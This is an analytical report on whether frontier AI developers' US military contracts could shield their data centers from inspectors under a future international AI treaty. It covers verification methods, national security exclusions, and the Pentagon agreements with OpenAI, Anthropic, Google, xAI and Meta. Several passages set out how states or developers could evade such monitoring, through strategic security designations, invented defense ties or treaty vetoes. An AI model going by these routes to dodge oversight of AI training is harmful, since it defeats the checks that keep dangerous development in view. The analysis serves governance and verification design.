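# Defense contracts of frontier AI developers as grounds for shielding facilities from inspection

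## What would AI inspectors need to see, and how could a defense contract stop them?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They now also work for the US military, in some cases on classified networks. Researchers and a few governments have begun to discuss international agreements that would limit or monitor the training of advanced AI. Such an agreement needs some way to check that its members comply, and the most direct is to send inspectors into the data centers where developers train their models on specialized chips. A government that did not want inspectors in a particular data center could say that the site is used for secret military work. Defense contracts would make that claim easier to make and harder for outsiders to dispute.

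As of December 2026, no AI inspection treaty is in force, so no developer has faced a treaty inspection. The risk that a defense contract could block one is an inference from what the contracts cover, what US law allows, and how states have behaved under older arms control treaties.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superhuman AI could well cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and monitors the chips that could carry them out. The four MIRI researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

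Britain's proposal is newer and much less detailed. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. One of the four aims in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The announcement does not specify who those experts would be, whether they would enter data centers, or what would happen at a site with military work. The effort also needs the United States and China to take part, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out, and those two countries have the most to hide from each other.

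### What an inspector would check

The MIRI draft mostly restricts training, the computation that creates or changes a model, rather than inference, which is running the finished model to get answers. An inspector therefore has to tell the two apart on chips that can do either. The draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, as training. A developer that only runs an existing model for the military is doing inference, but retraining that model on military data first would count as training.

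The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run takes. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

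An inspector would start by counting chips. Each state would hand over a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, giving locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The inspector would then compare the register with the chips on the racks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists other things to examine on site: the chips' activity logs, the building's total computing power, records of large training runs, and any signs of hardware tampering.

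Counting chips is not enough, because a permitted number of chips can quickly complete a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. An inspector who visited a data center of that size once a year would learn almost nothing about what happened between visits. The draft therefore provides for continuous verification, with some mix of resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. For any run that needs approval, inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present and agree in writing before training begins. They would also review the code and the training data. A US official would understandably balk at Chinese inspectors doing this in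 a building that also handles classified work.

Inspectors would also need to look for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses checking for hidden rooms inside known data centers, and combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth as large, while clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate. The frontier developers' main training sites are large enough to be easy to find, and their rough locations are widely known, so the difficulty for inspectors would be getting in.

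Getting in matters more for AI than it did for some older weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched the trucks that came out. They did not need to enter the factory, since a banned missile had to leave through the gate. A trained model can leave a data center over a cable, or never leave at all. An observer at the fence can measure power, heat and network traffic, which give some clues, but Scher and colleagues expect that reasonable assurance would take something inside the building as well. (How much inspectors could learn by technical means, without seeing the classified work, is a separate problem.)

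### Inspections and exclusions

Arms control treaties distinguish routine inspections from challenge inspections. A routine inspection is a planned visit to a site that a state has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, requested by a state that suspects another of a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site after the coalition's Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

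Both sorts of visit can expose information unrelated to the treaty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this to AI. The same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. To verify that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what workload they are running. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, and which facilities support national-security work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities, because the risk of leaks would make physical inspection much harder.

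Negotiators can deal with this mainly through managed access or a national security exclusion. Managed access means letting inspectors in while covering, removing or restricting what they may not see. As Wasil and colleagues describe it, inspectors in a data center might get enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training run is under way, but too little to see what tasks the chips are performing. A national security exclusion lets a state keep a site, activity or piece of information out of declarations and inspections on security grounds. The state applies it to a particular facility through a security designation, which labels that facility or activity as security-sensitive. Managed access, if it works, still lets inspectors check for unauthorized training, while a full exclusion prevents them from inspecting the chips at all.

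States have a legitimate interest in some protection of this kind, and would probably not sign an agreement without it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that the gap reflected a real conflict, because inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The negotiators never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive verification.

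Both countries then went on testing underground for decades. The other members of an agreement have an equally legitimate interest in preventing this, because an exclusion without limits gives states a place to move the prohibited activity. AI training would be easier to move than nuclear testing was. The arithmetic above suggests that a state could exceed the MIRI limit in an afternoon at a single excluded site with 100,000 H100s, however carefully inspectors watched every other data center in the country. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total.

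Their draft tries to satisfy both interests by giving sensitive sites a lighter inspection but no exemption. A military data center might face more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but someone would still have to verify that it was not doing dangerous AI work. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. On paper, then, a government that withholds evidence loses the use of its hardware rather than gaining an exemption.

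The draft's weak point is who decides which sites get lighter treatment and when challenge inspections happen. It does not define how sensitive a site must be to qualify for lighter treatment. The coalition's technical body would work out the arrangements, but the United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, could each veto its decisions. Challenge inspections need consensus in the same council, so either country could block one on its own soil without claiming that it had any secrets to protect. Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council that approves challenge inspections by majority vote. This removes the single-country veto but would presumably be harder for the United States and China to accept. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rather have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically,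 arguing that states have tended not to call for challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron.

### Three routes to a shield

Suppose that an agreement does contain a national security exclusion. A frontier developer's data center could end up behind it in three ways.

A defense contract could keep inspectors out to protect real secrets, without anyone acting in bad faith. A developer might adapt a model with classified data, or run it for an intelligence agency, in the same building where it trains its commercial models. If the government excludes the building from inspection to protect that work, inspectors can't see the commercial training either, unless the two can be separated.

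The government may instead want to hide the training itself and use the military work as a pretext. This is a strategic designation, meaning a security designation made mainly to escape inspection rather than to protect a real secret. A defense contract is useful cover because the building does hold something secret, which makes the claim partly true. Other countries cannot easily find out whether that secret justifies excluding the whole site, because they would need the inspection that the government has refused.

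A developer could also start the process itself. If it wanted to hide trade secrets or a training run that breaks the rules, it could seek defense work or secure status for its buildings in the hope that its government would then keep inspectors out. The government might go along knowingly, or it might act in good faith on a security concern without realizing that the company had created it to avoid inspection.

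A defense contract can keep inspectors out only if a government relies on it, because a company cannot invoke a treaty exclusion by itself. Treaties bind the states that join them, and a developer is not a party. In the MIRI draft, the nation rather than the building's owner must grant access to a suspected site, and each state promises to stop any entity in its jurisdiction from training above the limits. States pass such duties on to companies through domestic law, as the United States did for its chemical industry with a 1998 statute. If a developer cited a Pentagon contract to refuse inspectors, its government would have to make it admit them, or adopt the refusal as its own and answer for it to the other members.

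Companies do influence what governments decide, including which treaties get written. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. The convention still has no standing inspection system, though Daley attributes the protocol's failure to several disputes, only one of which was about commercial confidentiality.

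### Has any developer done this?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have used a defense contract to refuse an inspection. The nearest case, a pollution lawsuit in Mississippi, is only partly similar. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power its data centers, alleging that the company ran them without the required permits. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, citing national security.

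*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes the statement that the government filed in support. In it, Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, disclosed that US forces had used xAI's Grok model in combat operations against Iran and that the department relied on it for targeting and intelligence. He argued that if the suit shut down the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, which would impair the military's ability to do its job.

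That second step is the one that matters for inspections. Stanley argued from the military's use of a finished model to the need to protect the company's training capacity, and a government could use the same argument against inspectors. But as Terrill reports it, Stanley claimed that the military needed the data centers to keep running. He did not claim that outsiders would see secrets there, and nobody had asked to go inside. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post and so weaker evidence, reports that xAI later told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

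The argument has not ended the suit. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that in October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the case on its own authority. At the end of the month she also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. The reasons Bot Mutiny quotes from that ruling concern the plaintiffs' right to sue, the legal category of the turbines and the constitutionality of citizen lawsuits. They give little indication of how a court would treat a claim that inspectors must stay out because a data center holds military secrets.

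## What have the frontier developers agreed to do for the US military?

How well a defense contract could shield a data center from inspection depends on what the developer does under it. If the military runs a finished model on its own network, the secrets are on that network, and inspectors at the developer's training site probably wouldn't come across them. The government has a much better reason to keep inspectors out if secret and commercial training share a building. Most of what the developers and the Pentagon have disclosed since 2024 concerns running finished models. But the government has withheld large parts of the contracts, and some of the released parts also cover changing the models.

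### From bans to partnerships

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service. In February 2025, Google dropped a similar pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly meant to injure people. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, from September 2026, treats the two reversals as a measure of how far the industry has strayed from its early commitments. The reversals lifted restrictions the companies had set for themselves, but did not oblige either company to do any military work.

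Meta and Anthropic changed course in November 2024. Meta opened its Llama language models to US agencies for national security purposes, and Anthropic offered its Claude models to intelligence and defense agencies. Both relied on established government contractors to get through the security and procurement rules, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Anthropic's partners were Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, and Amazon, which supplies cloud computing. Meta needed less from its partners because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own machines. A contractor can therefore use it for secret work without using Meta's data centers.

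In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, announced that they would work together on defenses against drones. They also announced plans to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats, and few other public statements from this period mention training.

Anthropic went furthest in these years. The most reliable account of its work is the statement of undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in the company's later lawsuit against the government. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used "Claude Gov", a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. The department accessed them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In June 2025 Claude was also authorized for IL4 and IL5,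 the Pentagon's labels for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company site may hold or access classified information. A company can hold one without doing any classified work in its data centers, let alone training models there on classified data.

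As the court describes the work, Anthropic provided the model for the military's systems, either to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it could not see what users typed, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic had to train a new one and deliver that instead. This suggests that the training took place on Anthropic's side before delivery, and that the secrets arose later on the military's side. A government would find it hard to argue from this arrangement that inspectors must stay out of Anthropic's training sites. It could still point out that some of the training there served national security customers, since Claude Gov is a separate set of models.

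By early 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported. The military used it during the January raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's first large direct contracts with several frontier developers date from July 2025. On July 14, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government can spend, and the actual payments may be much smaller. The announcement had little detail beyond a plan to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

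Far more detail became public in September 2026, when The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had obtained the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They cover the July 2025 agreements and some later amendments, and the government blacked out much of the text.

The agreements require the four companies to build prototypes of AI tools that improve military advantage or decision-making. The intended uses include warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. According to The Intercept, the tools that the department now runs on its classified networks are based on these prototypes.

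The agreements also set up an exchange of information. The companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's plans for adopting AI, and datasets for testing models on military tasks. In return, they brief the department on how their newest models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google has also agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible use. Some of these briefings are classified. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through how they would handle a simulated scenario.

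The developers have agreed to do much more than sell software, but most of the work involves meetings. The government would have good reason to protect a secure office where engineers hear about military plans. That reason doesn't obviously apply to a data center, which might be in another state.

As part of their advisory work, the companies have agreed to forecast the risks of future models for the Pentagon, so that it can avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because the companies are assessing their own products. The advisory work could also affect inspections indirectly, because a developer that regularly advises the Pentagon on AI is well placed to persuade it that the developer's own buildings are sensitive. The released pages contain no sign that any developer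 has tried to do this.

The Pentagon hoped that the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refinement could mean retraining a model on new data or something much lighter, such as rewriting the instructions given to a finished model. Only retraining would count as training under the MIRI draft.

The later amendments added new items to what the companies must deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders therefore still cannot rule out that the agreements include training on military data.

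### OpenAI's "mission models"

One of the released documents started a dispute about whether it was a real contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the document, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's prototype agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the amendment defined as models that are designed for national security uses and have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request.

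OpenAI denies agreeing to this. It says that the document was an early draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the refusal language, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon now says that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

There is some reason to doubt this. The Intercept asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received is labeled a draft. A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003. When The Intercept first asked, the Justice Department lawyer handling the case confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The government promised the correct one but gave no date.

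It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted the clause, because nobody has published the final text. The Pentagon fairly clearly wanted it, since OpenAI says the department proposed the language.

The refinement matters more for inspections than the refusal rates. The contract OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section under the same heading, about testing, evaluating and refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text below it. How often a model refuses depends heavily on its training, though separate filters also play a part, so a developer that makes special models for the military is probably doing some training for that purpose. The public part of the contract does not show how much training that is, whether it involves classified data, or whose computers it uses.

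### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

Meanwhile, the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, its most established supplier, had begun to fail. In fall 2025 the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

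Anthropic's military customers already had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example. Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

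Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. They also discussed a follow-up deal for classified networks. The Intercept reports that Anthropic would not sign that deal without its two prohibitions.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, and cut it off from military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly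 refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. But on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all military systems within 180 days. The department also canceled its own contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

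Removing Anthropic's models took slightly longer than the planned 180 days. On September 10, just after that deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. The break was not quite total. In May the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, which Michael treated as a separate national security matter. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that two courts have since reached opposite conclusions on versions of the supply chain label issued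 under different laws. In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the case it lost.

The dispute is relevant because it shows how quickly a developer's military role can change, though neither side was arguing about inspections or access to data centers. In mid-February a government could have called Anthropic the only supplier of AI to the military's classified systems. Seven months later Anthropic had lost nearly all of that work. If an AI agreement let a state exclude a site from inspection because the company there holds a defense contract, the list of excluded sites could change every time a contract began or ended.

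### The agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. xAI had already reached a deal in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal on February 27, within hours of the action against Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main terms. The military may use its models for "all lawful purposes", which is close to the phrase that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it still prohibits using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. It argues that these prohibitions are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because the models run only in the cloud and not on drones or other equipment in the field, OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved.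 On March 2 the two sides added a more explicit ban on domestic surveillance, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

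The Intercept reads the published language as permitting anything the government considers legal. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing the law. The contract's section on "System Oversight" might help settle this, but the government redacted all of it.

The agreement shows that OpenAI stays more involved after delivery than Anthropic did. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI runs and updates the filters that check for misuse of its models, and under the February 27 contract it can send engineers to work inside military commands. Some of its staff therefore probably handle classified information routinely, which gives the government more to protect at OpenAI than it had at Anthropic. But the staff could do this work on military premises or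 in a cloud provider's secure facilities, in which case OpenAI's training sites might hold none of that information.

By some point in March, the Pentagon had OpenAI's models running and planned to add Google's Gemini next, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. Google's deal for classified work followed in the last week of April, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, which cites a Reuters report based on an unnamed source.

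On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Three are frontier developers: OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX. The others are the chipmaker Nvidia, the cloud providers Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public. All eight are to deploy their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that IL6 networks hold information classified up to the secret level and IL7 networks hold more restricted data.

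The announcement made the arrangements sound more settled than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department did not disclose when each model would become available or how much it was paying, if anything. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorization to operate on the classified networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*). OpenAI and xAI were clearly further along, since the military was already using their models. This fits the government's later statement in the Mississippi pollution case that US forces had used Grok against Iran.

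The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes only deployment and does not mention training or work inside the companies' own data centers. IL6 and IL7 are labels for network environments, so a company's model can run at IL7 while its own buildings have no special status. A government that cited the May agreements to exclude a training site from inspection would need to show a further connection between that site and the classified network.

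On July 6, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the department had given virtually no details of the contracts, despite earlier requests from Congress. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20, and for an explanation of any differences between them, including how xAI's February terms compared with the later ones. Michael had said publicly that every company except Anthropic agreed to serve the department in the same way, but outsiders could not check this without the contracts. Most of Warren's ten questions concern weapons, surveillance and how the department chose its suppliers. She did not ask where the companies do the work or whether they train models for the military, although the full contracts might well include this information.

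If a US senator can't find out what a contract covers, a foreign treaty partner has little chance of judging whether the contract justifies keeping inspectors away from a particular building.

### Meta's different position

Meta received none of the July 2025 awards and is not among the eight companies. Its main contribution is still Llama, which contractors can adapt and run without Meta's help. Meta is also indirectly linked to the military through Scale AI, a data company it backs. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract, five times the size of a September 2025 deal, to help sift through data and support decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

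That contract belongs to Scale, so it would be a weak basis for excluding Meta's own data centers from inspection. On the public evidence, Meta has the weakest military grounds of the five frontier developers for such an exclusion. It could gain stronger grounds quickly if it wanted them, since xAI and OpenAI went from prototype work to classified networks in only a few months.

### Do the agreements cover training?

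In most cases, the available text does not show what the developers have agreed to do. The clearest public commitment to train anything is in OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a private company. The prototype agreements and OpenAI's classified contract both mention refining models, but there is no public definition of "refining". The classified agreements of xAI and Google are not public, and in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release them. The table below lists only agreements and Meta's offer of Llama, not changes in company policy.

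| Developer | Agreement | Date | Classified? | Is training covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama offered to US security agencies and their contractors | November 2024 | Depends on the user | Not by Meta, but users can retrain the model themselves |
| Anthropic | Claude supplied through Palantir and Amazon; ended in 2026 | November 2024 | Yes | Anthropic trained the models before delivery; no public sign of training on classified data |
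| OpenAI | Partnership with Anduril on drone defense | December 2024 | Not stated | Yes, on Anduril's data |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Prototype agreements, up to $200 million each; Anthropic's canceled in 2026 | July 2025 | Partly; some briefings are classified | Unclear: "refinement" of models is mentioned, and later additions are redacted |
| xAI | Grok in classified systems | February 2026 | Yes | Unknown; contract not public |
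| OpenAI | Models on classified networks | February 27, 2026; amended March 2 | Yes | Unclear: the section on refining "mission models" is redacted |
| Google | Gemini for classified work | April 2026 | Yes | Unknown; contract not public |
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (xAI) | Deployment on IL6 and IL7 networks, alongside five other companies | May 1, 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned in the announcement; contracts not public |

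## Does the classified work happen where commercial models are trained?

Public evidence suggests that the classified work mostly happens elsewhere. Frontier developers train their models in commercial data centers, and the military runs copies of the finished models on separate classified networks. That could change if companies start training on classified data, or if commercial and military computing end up on the same campus. The Pentagon has plans that point toward both.

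### From the training cluster to the classified network

Training produces a file of weights, or model parameters. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the copies on other machines, so the military can run a model without using the data center where it was trained.

The developer may adapt the model for military customers first. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes a version of Claude that the company fine-tuned for classified networks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change how it behaves. National security agencies asked Anthropic for improvements such as better handling of classified information, stronger skills in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data. The resulting Claude Gov models are also less likely to refuse to read classified documents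 or help with military operations. Anthropic does not say that it used classified data for this training, and it may not have needed to. For example, a developer could teach a model to accept documents marked secret by training it on invented ones.

After Anthropic delivers a new model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it before approving it for use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

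Other companies often run the classified copy, as Palantir and Amazon did for Claude. But Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ from one Pentagon system to another, so what the court found about Claude may not be true of Grok or Gemini.

Some of the developers' employees need security clearances, mainly those who help the military use or test the models. Anthropic says its staff have government clearance for classified work and that it helped the Department of Energy evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment in 2024. The engineers who train the commercial models presumably don't need clearances for that job.

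### What comes back to the developer

Running a model does not change its weights. To answer questions about secret documents, the military's systems can use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a private library of classified reports that the analyst has permission to see. It then passes the relevant details to a commercial model on a secure server, which uses them to write an answer. Operators often set these systems to erase the exchange afterwards, so the model does not retain the secret information.

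Some information flows back to the developer, though in Anthropic's case it seems to be very little. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores users' prompts for risk, but the court found that Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. OpenAI probably learns more, since it runs its own safety filters and says its researchers will help improve the systems over time. The 2025 prototype agreements also let the Pentagon give all four companies datasets for testing their models. If a company kept a classified dataset in its training cluster, the training site would hold a real secret. There is no public sign that any company has done this, and companies could run such tests on the classified network instead.

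An inspector at a training site would therefore see chips, power meters and records of commercial training runs, but no intelligence reports or lists of targets. The most sensitive military information there would probably be the data used to fine-tune the military version. For example, a rival might infer where US agencies are focusing from a list of the languages they wanted Claude to learn. The government could reasonably withhold that data from inspectors, but it would not need to bar them from the site.

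### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in data centers accredited for secret work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

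This would be a big change because, as far as is publicly known, earlier contracts let companies train only older image-recognition models, and only on commercially available data. A language model trained on surveillance reports may store some of their content in its weights, and the right prompts could later extract it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that this would break the rule that analysts see only what their work requires. For example, an Iraq specialist could ask the model for the real names of informants in Asia. Raymond runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, the main alternative to such training, so he has a commercial interest in making this argument. But the problem is real and may well limit how much secret data the Pentagon ever uses for training.

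The plan would give the government a strong reason to restrict access to the accredited data centers, but no new reason to restrict access to the commercial cluster that trained the original model, as long as the two are in different places. However, a developer could find it cheaper to have part of its own campus accredited as a classified enclave, a physically and electronically separate area that may hold classified information. Classified training would then take place at a commercial training site.

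No site or contract for this training is publicly known as of December 2026. A Pentagon official told German in April that the department wanted AI tools at every classification level, but would not discuss the timeline or the systems' design. The blacked-out section on refining "mission models" in OpenAI's contract could conceivably cover such training, or something much more modest.

### Commercial data centers on military land

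The Army's plans are further along. In late March it conditionally chose two companies to build large data centers on its land and began exclusive negotiations with them. The investment firm Carlyle would get about 1,400 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne would get about 1,200 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost around $2 billion. These details come from 李's *以土地换算力* ("trading land for computing power"), a Chinese-language article that draws on the Financial Times. The companies would pay to build and run the data centers, and the Army would get computing capacity in return for its land.

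The same article reports that the Army's long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing, the processing of sensitive military data, and a power supply. Some verification researchers want to avoid this combination. The Fort Bliss site could begin operating in fiscal 2027, which has already started, and the Dugway site in fiscal 2029.

In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids close on January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army's notice invites "commercial power generation facilities and data centers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The Army will accept a power plant alone but not a data center alone, so it seems to want electricity at least as much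 as computing. The Air Force has sought developers for several of its own bases since 2025.

None of this yet puts a frontier developer's training cluster on a base. Carlyle and CyrusOne don't train frontier models, though either could rent space to a company that does. If that happened, inspectors would have to cross a military base to reach a commercial building. The government could object to the visit even if nobody in that building did classified work. Its concern about what inspectors might see on the way would be reasonable, but an escort and a fixed route would address most of it.

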